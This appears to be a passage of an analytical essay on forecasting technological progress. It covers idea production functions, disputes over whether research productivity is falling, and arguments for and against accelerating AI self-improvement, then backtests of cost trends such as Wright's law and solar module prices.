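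Hanson said that to complete the model, Moravec needed to specify how many trials AI would take, what each would cost, and how the number of trials depended on the number of researchers. He would have preferred an economic "production function", an equation that calculates the rate of successful trials from the number of researchers and the power of their machines. He noted that if researchers were just as productive in very large numbers, the best plan would be to stop AI research, wait until hardware was cheap enough, and then hire millions of people at once. Few people would expect that plan to work, so a realistic production function needs diminishing returns to hiring more researchers at the same time.

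The exchange also shows that research inputs are easy to miscount. Moravec spent part of a 1992 sabbatical adapting a robot program to a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 processors. Because the processors communicated slowly, he never got more than about 40 million instructions per second out of it, only twice the speed of the computer on his desk. Counting processors would have badly overestimated his resources.

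### The idea production function

Growth economists already had an equation of the kind Hanson asked for, though with accumulated knowledge in place of computing power:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = d \times R^a \times A^p$$

$A$ is the stock of ideas, and $dA/dt$ is the amount that researchers add to it each year. Nobody can count ideas, so economists use a measure of the technology those ideas produce, such as transistors per chip. $R$ is research effort. The constant $d$ on the right-hand side only sets the scale.

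The exponent $a$ determines how much the yearly addition grows when more people do research at the same time. If $a = 1$, doubling the number of researchers doubles the yearly addition. If $a = 0.5$, the same doubling raises the addition by only 41%, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work.

The exponent $p$ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If $p$ is positive, existing ideas help researchers find more, as when better computers help engineers design chips. If $p$ is zero, the stock of existing ideas makes no difference, and constant effort adds the same amount every year. If $p$ is negative, constant effort adds less each year as the stock grows, because researchers have already found the easiest ideas.

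Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate, $g = d R^a A^{p-1}$. The economist Paul Romer set both $a$ and $p$ to 1 in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), which removes the stock of ideas from the growth rate and leaves $g = dR$. In this model, a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate.

Charles Jones, in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), pointed out that the number of researchers had risen several-fold since the Second World War, yet economic growth had not sped up. He proposed a $p$ below 1. The term $A^{p-1}$ then shrinks as $A$ grows and pulls the growth rate down. Growth can stay steady only if $R^a$ rises just fast enough to make up for this. If effort grows at rate $n$, then $R^a$ grows at rate $a \times n$, while $A^{p-1}$ shrinks at rate $(1-p) \times g$. Setting the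 two equal gives

$$g = \frac{a \times n}{1-p}$$

In Romer's model the growth rate depends on the number of researchers, but in Jones's the long-run growth rate depends on how fast that number grows. An economy that starts above this long-run rate slows towards it, and one that starts below it speeds up.

Suppose that $a = 1$ and $p = -2$. If effort grows by 4% a year, the steady growth rate is 4% divided by 3, or 1.3%. If effort stays constant, the equation becomes $A^2 \, dA = d \cdot R \, dt$, where the $d$ before $R$ is a constant. Integrating gives $A^3 = A_0^3 + 3dRt$, so in the long run technology improves as the cube root of time. The table compares the two cases from the same starting level and growth rate, with continuous compounding.

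| Year | Level if effort grows 4% a year | Growth rate | Level if effort is constant | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.3% | 1.00 | 1.3% |
| 25 | 1.40 | 1.3% | 1.26 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 1.95 | 1.3% | 1.44 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 3.79 | 1.3% | 1.71 | 0.3% |

If research effort stays constant, technology keeps improving, but the first doubling takes 175 years and the second takes another 1,400. With growing effort, each doubling takes 52 years, but research effort must reach about 55 times its starting level by year 100.

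None of these cases involves acceleration in the strict sense. With $p$ below 1, the growth rate can keep rising only if effort grows at an ever higher rate. If $p$ is above 1, growth accelerates even with constant effort, and the curve is hyperbolic. Under this equation, the argument about past acceleration therefore depends on how fast effort will grow and how large $p$ is.

### Bloom and colleagues' measurements

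Other economists defended the idea that research productivity is constant by arguing that Jones had looked at the wrong totals. As an economy grows, it makes more kinds of product. If the number of products rises as fast as the number of researchers, each product gets the same research effort as before and can keep improving at the same rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by measuring research effort and progress for individual products as well as for the whole economy.

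They defined research productivity as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the research effort devoted to it. For most of their cases, they measured effort as research and development spending, including spending on equipment, divided by the wage of highly educated workers. This is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. If spending doubles only because wages have doubled, effort has not changed. For individual diseases, they counted scientific publications and clinical trials instead.

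| Field and period | Measure of progress | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Percentage growth in transistors per chip | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold |
| Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, from about 1970 | Percentage growth in yield per acre | Up for every crop | Down about 5% a year on average |
| New drugs, from 1970 | Number of drugs approved | Up about 9-fold | Down about 5-fold |
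| Cancers and heart disease, from 1975 | Years of life saved | Up, by publications and trials | Down between 1.2-fold and 25-fold |
| Whole US economy, 1930s–2000s | Percentage growth in total factor productivity | Up about 23-fold | Down 41-fold |

The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% or so a year, so the 18-fold rise in research effort only kept the rate from falling. Research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year, halving about every ten years. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues used total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. Its growth slowed while research effort rose, so research productivity fell by a larger factor than effort increased. They estimated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep economic growth per person steady.

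Other measurements also show research productivity falling. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a count of over forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. This fall is much steeper than the fivefold one in the table, partly because it starts earlier and probably also because spending is adjusted for prices instead of wages, and researchers' pay has risen faster than prices. Thorstad also cites a study of farming in developed countries, where research spending rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991 while growth in yields fell by 15%.

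The exact size of the fall is much less certain. An article from Stanford's business school about an earlier version of the chip study reported that research effort had risen 78-fold since 1971, over four times the published figure (Stanford GSB, 2017). The research team could evidently reach very different totals for the same industry by changing how it counted.

These results also give rough values for $p$. If $a = 1$, research productivity falls at $(1-p)$ times the growth rate of the technology. For chips, research productivity fell by 6.7% a year while transistor counts grew by 35%, so $1-p = 0.19$ and $p$ is about 0.8. For the US economy, research productivity fell by a little over 5% a year while total factor productivity grew by between 1.5% and 2%, so $p$ is about −2, the value used in the table of levels above. Each doubling of the economy's productivity therefore made further percentage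 gains about eight times harder, while each doubling of transistor counts made them only slightly harder. Research productivity for chips still fell 18-fold because transistor counts doubled so many times.

### Disputes over the measurements

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues objected in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021) that these results depend on what counts as an idea. The same data show research productivity falling 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each chip idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rising about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. *Should-Read*, a short note from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, likewise questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

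Guzey and colleagues give a made-up example in which a constant number of researchers works on wheat for forty years. The yield starts at 100 bushels an acre and grows by 3% a year at first, slowing to 2% by the end. The yearly gain rises from 3 bushels an acre to 5.4, so research productivity has risen by 80% if measured in bushels, but fallen by a third if measured by percentage growth.

Guzey and colleagues also found that Bloom and colleagues measured progress inconsistently, using percentage growth for chips, crops and the whole economy but years of life saved for diseases. Bloom and colleagues made this exception because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady amount instead of a steady percentage. Guzey and colleagues argue that choosing the measure to fit the historical pattern always produces steady output, so any increase in researchers must show up as a fall in productivity.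 For one of the medical results, they calculate that productivity would have fallen 1.9-fold using percentage growth and risen 1.2-fold using a logarithmic measure.

Bloom and his co-authors replied that ideas have no natural unit and that their paper is about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They argued that if even linear growth needs exponentially more research, exponential growth must need still more. This is a good answer for anyone extrapolating a trend. Moore's law describes growth at a steady percentage rate, so a forecaster needs to know what it takes to sustain that rate. But the critics are right that the paper's title suggests a finding about ideas in general.

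The choice of unit also matters less outside chips. Guzey and colleagues observe that US total factor productivity has grown by about the same amount each year since 1950. Research effort rose several-fold over that period, so each researcher added less even in absolute terms. For the whole economy, measuring growth in fixed amounts rather than percentages makes the fall in research productivity smaller but does not reverse it.

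A more serious problem is that results for single products may not apply to technology as a whole. Bloom said in an interview that progress in any one area, such as the horse and cart, obviously slows down eventually, and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to offset this. Studying transistors cannot answer that question, just as studying vacuum tubes in 1940 could not have shown that transistors were coming. Bloom and colleagues therefore needed their figures for the whole economy, which depend on total factor productivity.

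Guzey and colleagues think this statistic is useless as a measure of innovation. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although real income per person had roughly doubled. It also leaves out most of the value of free goods. People use Wikipedia far more than they used the Encyclopaedia Britannica, but Britannica's sales counted towards economic output, while Wikipedia has almost no revenue to count.

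These examples show that total factor productivity can be badly wrong about a single decade or country. But the error could explain away a 41-fold fall only if it had grown enormously since the 1930s. Statisticians also missed much of the value of earlier inventions, such as antibiotics and refrigerators, so it is not clear that the share they miss has risen that much. The figure for the economy is best read as evidence of the direction of change, because the size is very uncertain.

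### Counting researchers

Critics have also questioned how research effort is counted. Large chip companies do plenty of research unrelated to packing more transistors onto a chip. When Bloom and colleagues used patents to exclude some of it, the 18-fold rise in effort shrank to eightfold. Guzey and colleagues lower the estimate further by adding their own assumptions. If the number of uses for semiconductors doubled, only half of the remaining research concerns chip density, which leaves a fourfold rise. If software companies drew away the most talented engineers and the average chip researcher became a quarter as productive, effective effort did not rise. If chip companies also became older and more bureaucratic, halving what each researcher achieved, ideas became twice as easy to find.

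The critics call this exercise hypothetical and say they find it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. The exercise shows that 18 is not a precise figure, but the extra adjustments are guesses, and all of them move the figure in the same direction. Bloom and his co-authors replied by asking whether anyone really believed that the effective number of equally able researchers working on Moore's law worldwide was the same in 1975 and 2005.

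Dividing research spending by wages is supposed to adjust for talent, because less able researchers should earn less and therefore count for less. Guzey and colleagues argue that pay varies far too little with talent for this to work. Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976. The average for men with a four-year degree was about $20,500, and Wozniak was surely more than 22% better at designing computers than an ordinary graduate. If an industry replaces such people with average ones at similar pay, its real research effort falls but its measured effort doesn't. Some of the measured fall in research productivity may therefore be a fall in average talent. A company that must keep expanding its research staff would still face this decline in talent, because the best people are scarce.

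Duplicated work may also explain part of the fall in research productivity, but it cannot explain all of it. In the production function, duplication means an $a$ below 1. If $a = 0.5$, an 18-fold rise in researchers counts as only a 4.2-fold rise in effective effort, and the fall in research productivity is correspondingly smaller. But if ideas had not become harder to find ($p = 1$, as Romer assumed), even badly coordinated extra researchers would have raised the growth rate somewhat. The growth rate of transistor counts stayed the same, so $a$ would have to be zero, meaning that the extra researchers contributed nothing.

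The steady growth rate depends on $a/(1-p)$, and many pairs of $a$ and $p$ give the same ratio. A forecaster who knows that ratio can work out how fast effort must grow without knowing whether duplication or a shortage of easy ideas is slowing progress. They would need to tell these apart to predict what happens if effort stops growing, because a constant number of researchers creates no extra duplication but still uses up easy ideas.

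In a 2018 interview, Romer said his 1990 model predicted far too much acceleration as the number of researchers grew, and that Jones was right that some kind of diminishing returns must offset it. Guzey and colleagues, who quote this interview, also say the evidence rules out Romer's 1990 model. They disagree with Bloom and colleagues mainly over whether anyone has measured ideas well enough to say how hard ideas are to find.

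### Later studies

Economists and sociologists have since tried other measures of output. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon argued that total factor productivity in the United States and other countries has mostly grown by constant amounts, not constant percentages. If he is right, forecasters who extrapolate a constant percentage rate for the whole economy have been using the wrong curve, and percentage growth rates should keep slowly falling even if nothing goes wrong.

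In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) looked at citations to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They called a work disruptive if later authors cited it without citing the work it built on, and found that average disruptiveness had dropped sharply over several decades. Holst and colleagues (2024) replied that much of the drop came from records with missing references, which are more common among older works and are scored as highly disruptive. Park's team has defended its result, but a measure so sensitive to missing data adds little to the evidence from spending and output.

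The strongest challenge to Bloom and colleagues is *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2025), which matches 46 years of US patents to the firms that own them. It reports that patents per researcher have risen and that the relationship between patents and firms' growth has been fairly stable, while growth unrelated to patenting has declined. This suggests that some of the measured fall in research productivity has causes outside the laboratory, such as firms adopting new methods more slowly. But companies also file patents to protect themselves in lawsuits, so more patents per researcher need not mean more ideas.

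Which of these explanations is right matters more for the economy than for particular technologies. Slow adoption could explain disappointing national productivity, but not why chip companies needed so many more engineers to keep doubling transistor counts.

### Thorstad's case against accelerating growth

Thorstad uses these findings against the "singularity hypothesis", the claim that self-improving AI systems will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones left are warier and live deeper. Replacing human researchers with artificial ones would not make the remaining problems easier, he argues, because the difficulty lies in the problems and not in who works on them. He grants that machines could more easily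 master a large body of existing knowledge, and that the need to do this is one reason research has become harder for people.

Growth can stay fast even as research productivity falls, as the history of Moore's law shows, and Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders of the singularity hypothesis include falling productivity in their models. But given these findings, one cannot assume from past exponential growth alone that the same effort will continue it. Thorstad argues that a small decline in productivity becomes a large one when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement. He concludes that defenders of the hypothesis need strong evidence, but he does not claim to have shown that it is impossible.

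He adds that one slow step can hold back a whole process. If programmers could eliminate nine-tenths of a program's running time, the remaining tenth would still limit the program to ten times its original speed. AI systems might quickly improve their own software but then have to wait for people to build chip factories and power stations, which also face physical limits.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The chess and Go results are weak support for his argument because, here too, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the choice of unit. Both games use Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one and an 800-point lead means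 about a hundred to one. If a program's rating rises by a steady amount each year, its progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in its odds against a fixed opponent.

Thorstad is more convincing about evidence from early successes. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence leads to at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, he pointed out that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person, produced a computer, while the average person would have produced nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest improvements were still available. It gives no information about returns after decades of work.

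### Yudkowsky on reinvested intelligence

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design an even better machine, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as a question about returns on investment. He asks how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, and whether that gain is enough to enable another improvement at least as large.

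He illustrates the question with the first artificial nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. The crucial number was $k$, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The reaction dies away when $k$ is below 1 and grows exponentially when it is above 1. Fermi's team raised $k$ to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. Had $k$ been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could approach the threshold safely because he understood the process. Someone who only watched the graph and kept adding uranium, expecting the reaction to behave as before, might have destroyed the laboratory.

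Yudkowsky uses $k$ to label three views about AI, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. On the most pessimistic view, $k$ is well below 1 because exponentially more computing brings only linear gains. An AI that invests an amount of work $w$ then gains $\log(w)$, and reinvesting the gain adds almost nothing. With $w = 1{,}000$ and natural logarithms, the return is 6.908 at first and 6.915 after reinvestment, and further reinvestment hardly changes it.

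If $k$ is only slightly above 1, AI behaves like the world economy, in which people have reinvested their discoveries for many decades and growth has stayed roughly exponential. Machines gradually take over more of the work and growth speeds up, but no single system outpaces the rest of the world. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.

Yudkowsky defends the view that $k$ could be far above 1, because people have never been able to use the profits from agriculture or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, and an AI could do the equivalent. He also argues that human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each substantial gain in intelligence. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. It also shares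 the weakness of Moravec's comparison. Evolution and engineers search in different ways, so a problem that got no harder for evolution may still get harder for engineers.

The idea production function makes this disagreement more precise. Suppose each 1% improvement in the technology raises research effort by $s$%, because the technology itself does research. Then $R$ is proportional to $A^s$, and the yearly addition to $A$ is proportional to $A^{p + as}$. Growth accelerates if $p + as$ is greater than 1, stays exponential if it equals 1, and slows if it is less.

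If $a$ and $s$ are both 1, growth accelerates only if $p$ is positive. With the US economy's value of −2, growth would slow even though every improvement went straight back into research, while with the value of 0.8 for chips, it would accelerate. The measurements of Bloom and colleagues therefore do not settle the question for either Thorstad or Yudkowsky. Thorstad can reply that $s$ is much smaller than 1, since doubling the number of transistors on a chip far less than doubles the research that a computer can do. For chips, if $a$ is 1, $s$ would need to be only about 0.2 to reach the threshold, but nobody has measured $s$ for a system that improves itself.

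Before AI, technology contributed to further research mostly by supporting a larger population, which matters for growth over millennia. Over the past century, the number of researchers also grew because governments and companies chose to spend more on research, so past trends provide little direct evidence about $s$.

### Forecasting when the yield is falling

The factory comparison works best for total output over a short period. In the example with $p = -2$, if effort suddenly stopped growing, technology would improve by 12% over ten years, against 14% if effort kept growing by 4% a year. A forecast that extended the old trend would be only slightly too high. The error is larger for technologies that improve quickly. With the values for chips, ten years of constant effort would raise transistor counts about 15-fold, compared with 33-fold if effort kept growing at the old rate.

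Forecasting progress over longer periods requires forecasting research effort. A car plant with the same workers and machines can build about as many cars next year as this year. A research programme is more like a mine in which miners have to dig deeper each year for the same amount of ore. The owners can keep output steady for a long time, but only by hiring more miners. If 1% of a constant workforce does research, and effort grows by 4% a year through hiring alone, everyone will be a researcher in about 115 years. Growth in effort would slow well before then unless machines took over the work. A long record of steady progress is therefore less reassuring, because it may depend on a rise in effort that cannot continue.

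The comparison with a factory also fails for specific inventions, because a forecaster rarely knows how many trials an invention still needs, whereas a plant manager knows how many steps it takes to build a car. Hanson asked Moravec for this number, among other quantities. Moravec could estimate when computers would be fast enough for human-level AI, but he had no figure for how much trial and error it would take to program them.

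## Backtests of cost and performance trends

A backtest shows how well a forecasting method would have worked if people had used it in the past. Suppose somebody has recorded a technology's cost every year from 1970 to 1990. The tester hides everything after 1975, fits a trend to the six years that remain, and forecasts the cost for each year from 1976 to 1990. The tester compares these forecasts with the real costs, moves the cutoff forward a year, and repeats until the record runs out, which yields 120 forecasts in total.

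A backtest is much stronger evidence than a close fit to past data, because a formula with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any record and still forecast badly.

### Six formulas compared

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) backtested six cost-prediction formulas on 62 technologies. The researchers used every record they could find with at least ten consecutive years of both unit cost and production, and adjusted all costs for inflation. Most of the technologies were in chemicals, computer hardware or energy, and the longest record covered 39 years.

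| Formula | What cost depends on | How well it forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright's law, lagged | Cumulative production one year earlier | Close to Wright's law |
| Moore's law | Time | Nearly as good, slightly worse over long periods |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse over long periods |
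| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Fitted past costs well but forecast badly |

Nordhaus's formula failed even though it combines the two most successful ones. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so it is hard to tell from a short record how much of a fall in cost to attribute to each. The fitted weights then depend heavily on random noise, and the forecasts go wrong as soon as the noise changes.

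The differences between the other five formulas were small. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, with beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium among the easiest to forecast. A forecaster therefore gains little by choosing Wright's law over Moore's, and the predictability of the technology matters more.

Even the better formulas made large errors. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges show the typical error, not the largest plausible one, so an error of a factor of two after eleven years, or about five after twenty-one, would not be unusual.

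### A random walk with drift

Solar costs had risen above their long-run trend in the years before 2009, and the formula used for this solar forecast predicted that they would drop back to the trend line the following year. That is reasonable if the rise was temporary, but many cost changes last, and a forecast that ignores the latest price will then be wrong from the start.

Farmer and Lafond avoided this problem by using a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a cost that jumps above the old trend has no tendency to return to it. The forecaster starts from the latest cost and assumes that it will keep changing at the average rate of recent years. This average depends only on the first and last costs in the period used, because the ups and downs in between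 cancel out.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant. They made 8,212 forecasts, each based on only five yearly changes, and 6,391 of these were for twenty years ahead or less. Many of the forecasts overlap, so they are far from independent. Long records also produce many more forecasts than short ones, and the 79-year record for American milk accounts for 2,701 of the 8,212. They found much the same pattern when they gave every technology equal weight.

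Their model implies a formula for how large the errors should be. If a forecaster uses $m$ yearly changes to predict the cost $T$ years ahead, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(T+\frac{T^2}{m}\right)$$

in units of the technology's estimated yearly variance. The first $T$ in the brackets comes from future shocks, which add up year after year. The term $T^2/m$ comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the drift. A mistake of one percentage point a year becomes a mistake of about ten points after ten years, and using more past data makes such mistakes smaller. The fraction in front of the brackets allows for the fact that the forecaster must also estimate the variance from the same few years.

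For a forecast ten years ahead, the formula gives $2 \times (10 + 20) = 60$ with five yearly changes and $\frac{19}{17} \times (10 + 5)$, or about 17, with twenty. The square root of each result, multiplied by the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, is the typical error in the natural log of cost. For solar modules, that standard deviation was about 0.15, so the typical ten-year error in cost is a factor of about 3.2 with five yearly changes and 1.9 with twenty.

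Under the same model, future shocks add equally to the errors of extrapolation and of the naive forecast that cost will not change. The naive forecast also omits the drift, while extrapolation estimates it with some error. Extrapolation therefore has the smaller expected squared error only if the size of the drift, divided by the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, is larger than $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. With five yearly changes, this threshold is 0.45. The ratio for solar modules is 0.67, well above the threshold. For primary aluminium, whose cost fell by about 2% a year with shocks of about 8%, the ratio is only 0.25, so a forecaster would need more than sixteen yearly changes for extrapolation to beat the naive forecast.

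### Correlated shocks and broken trends

The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. In Farmer and Lafond's backtests, squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted. They attribute this mainly to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast or slow improvement is often followed by another like it. Good and bad years therefore cancel out less than they would if the shocks were independent.

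Farmer and Lafond added a number, $\theta$, for the fraction of each year's shock that carries over into the next year. With $\theta = 0.63$, the model matched the size of the forecast errors at almost every horizon up to twenty years. In the ten-year example, which uses twenty yearly changes, this value of $\theta$ raises the expected squared error from about 17 to about 30.

However, they chose 0.63 because it matched the errors. When they estimated $\theta$ directly from the cost records, they got an average of about 0.25, which gives predicted errors that are too small. The records may be too short to estimate $\theta$ well. Or the drift may sometimes change, which the model does not include, and the higher value of $\theta$ may make up for this. The agreement between predicted and actual errors is therefore less impressive than it looks, although a single value of $\theta$ could easily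 have failed to fit all twenty horizons.

Farmer and Lafond's data include structural breaks, which are lasting changes in a trend. The model still worked partly because it starts again from the latest cost each year and soon stops using data from the old trend. A break therefore ruins the forecasts made just before it, but not those made ten years later. They also included the errors caused by breaks in the pooled record they used to set their error bars. If future breaks are about as common and as large as past ones, the error bars already allow for them. This is a good answer to the objection that trends sometimes break, but it doesn't help predict which trend will break next.

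Another test was whether rates of improvement stay constant. Forecast errors kept shrinking as the period of past data used grew from four yearly changes to sixteen, by about as much as they should if rates were constant. If rates kept changing, old data would mislead, and forecasts based on only the last few years would do best. Fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough to test longer periods. At horizons beyond eleven years, the forecasts showed some sign of bias, with actual progress slightly slower than predicted.

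### The solar forecast so far

Farmer and Lafond's best-known forecast, for the price of solar modules in 2030, has four years left to run. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the trend implied a price of about $0.15 in 2030, in 2013 dollars. The model's 95% range for 2030 is wide, from about $0.02 to more than $1.10, so it gives a 5% chance that the price will be no lower than in 2013.

Module prices have fallen much faster than the trend. The central forecast for 2025 was about $0.25. Shaw (2026), in *The factors shaping Chinese module prices*, cites figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that put Chinese modules at record lows of $0.07 to $0.09 in 2024 and 2025. General prices in the United States have risen by about a third since 2013, so this is $0.05 to $0.07 in 2013 dollars, about a quarter of the central forecast and close to the bottom of the 95% range for 2025.

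Chinese export prices for modules then rose by more than 30% in January 2026, according to pv magazine's *China PV module prices expected to hit $0.12/W in H2* (2026). One cause was that exporters would lose their value-added tax rebates on 1 April (Liu, 2026, *China to Cancel VAT Export Rebates for Solar Products From April*). The consultancy Rystad Energy expected the increase to be brief, according to the headline of PV Tech's *Rising Chinese module prices will be ‘short-term’, says Rystad Energy*. Even from $0.12 per watt, the price would have to rise about ninefold by 2030 to match the 2013 price after inflation. The outcome to which Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance now looks considerably less likely than that.

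Part of the fall came from manufacturers selling at a loss rather than from technical progress. Wood Mackenzie judged the record-low prices to be below the cost of production, and PV Tech's *Chinese government policies and production cuts to drive up module prices* reports that China's four largest solar manufacturers lost $1.54 billion in half a year. The recent figures are also for China, where modules are cheaper than in countries that tax imports, whereas Farmer and Lafond used average selling prices. Adjusting for both differences would put the actual outcome somewhat closer to the forecast.

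Solar modules are only one technology, so this result cannot show whether the method is well calibrated. The 2013 forecast was good enough to tell whether modules would get cheaper, but not to give their 2025 price to within 50%.

### Does production drive costs down?

Governments that subsidise new technologies are betting on Wright's law, since under Moore's law extra production would not make costs fall any faster. The backtests offer little help in choosing between the two, because the laws' predictions differ only when the growth rate of production changes, and production of most of the technologies grew at a fairly constant percentage rate.

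*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* compares the laws on 51 of the technologies that Farmer and Lafond used. Wright's law performs only slightly better, even though its backtests use actual figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not know.

Cumulative production is a running total, so one good or bad year barely affects it. If annual production grows by about 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the total's growth rate has a standard deviation of only about 2 points. The total rises so smoothly that its effect on costs is hard to distinguish from the effect of time. For solar modules, the study estimates that each doubling of cumulative production reduced costs by 23%. If production keeps growing at its past rate, both laws predict that costs will fall by about 11% a year.

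Forecasters who use Wright's law to predict future costs must also predict production, and those predictions can be badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the past exponential growth of solar energy, which suggested that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They had tested their cost forecasts but not this method. In 2024, solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and a smaller share of its energy.

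Even a perfect correlation between production and cost would not show that production causes costs to fall, because falling costs can also increase demand and so raise production. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examines American military production during the Second World War, where falling costs could not be the main reason production rose. The armed forces ordered tanks and aircraft because they needed them in battle, largely regardless of price. Production also rose steeply and then fell, which makes it possible to separate the effect of experience from that of time.

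Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and dropped sharply by the following spring. The hours of labour needed to build each car kept falling. Wright's law predicts this, because cumulative production keeps growing even when monthly production falls. If only the scale of production mattered, as Goddard's formula assumes, the hours should have gone back up when monthly production dropped.

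The researchers used three datasets to estimate how much of the fall in cost came from experience with each product and how much from a time trend shared by all products.

| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Fall for each doubling of cumulative production, apart from the time trend | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per unit, 152 records | About 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
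| Unit costs of more than 500 products | About 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven branches of the military | About 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Once experience and time were accounted for, the amount produced in a given month made almost no difference. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress both mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

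The evidence is strongest for hours of labour. For contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when the researchers gave each branch its own time trend, though the estimates were so uncertain that the original effect could still be real. They had also removed one branch, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing, because its prices had risen. They also had to guess how much experience manufacturers had when the records began, but they report that no plausible guess would raise the share due to the time trend above about 70%.

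The study does not identify what "experience" or "time" consists of. Workers may have learned by repetition, or companies may have done more research on the products they made most. The time trend could include better machinery, ideas borrowed from other industries and wartime research. Most factories made large numbers of a fixed design, so the results may not apply to technologies whose designs keep changing.

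Still, this is the best evidence here that falling costs depend partly on what people do, not only on the passage of time. It is consistent with the measurements of research, in which steady progress required growing effort.

Some researchers already use these methods to advise on policy. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) used methods they had backtested on more than 50 technologies to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. They then compared three scenarios for the global energy system and found that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save trillions of dollars, even without counting the climate damage avoided. They also note that most earlier models had overestimated the cost of renewable energy.

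The energy forecasts depend on how much of each technology people build. In the fast scenario, costs fall partly because production grows quickly. If the wartime result applies to energy, roughly half of that fall might happen anyway, and the benefit of moving fast would be smaller than a simple version of Wright's law implies. The backtests covered the costs of individual technologies but not the cost of an entire energy system, which includes power lines, storage and backup.

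### What the records leave out

The most serious weakness of these tests is the choice of technologies. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, crude oil, petrol, gas pipelines and American corn. They used each technology's whole record to judge whether it was improving, including the years they then tried to forecast, so a forecaster working in the past could not have made the same selection.

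The paper checked whether its results depended on a few unusual cases by removing half of the 53 technologies at random and repeating the test. The results hardly changed. But this check does not answer the objection that the sample is biased, because removing technologies at random leaves the bias in place.

Leaving out technologies whose costs rose or hardly fell greatly exaggerates how often technologies improve, but it probably exaggerates the persistence of trends much less. Such technologies are not necessarily hard to forecast. Nuclear power's cost rose by an average of about 14% a year in Farmer and Lafond's data, and someone who extrapolated that trend would have expected further increases. Farmer and Lafond dropped refined sugar because its cost was hardly falling, yet it was one of the easiest products for Nagy and colleagues to forecast. Still, nobody can be sure of the effect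 on persistence without running the test on all 66 technologies.

The bias also comes from how the data are collected. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* warns that its records come from published studies of experience curves and are unlikely to be representative. People tend to collect cost data on products that sell well and keep getting cheaper, and products that failed early seldom have ten years of cost data.

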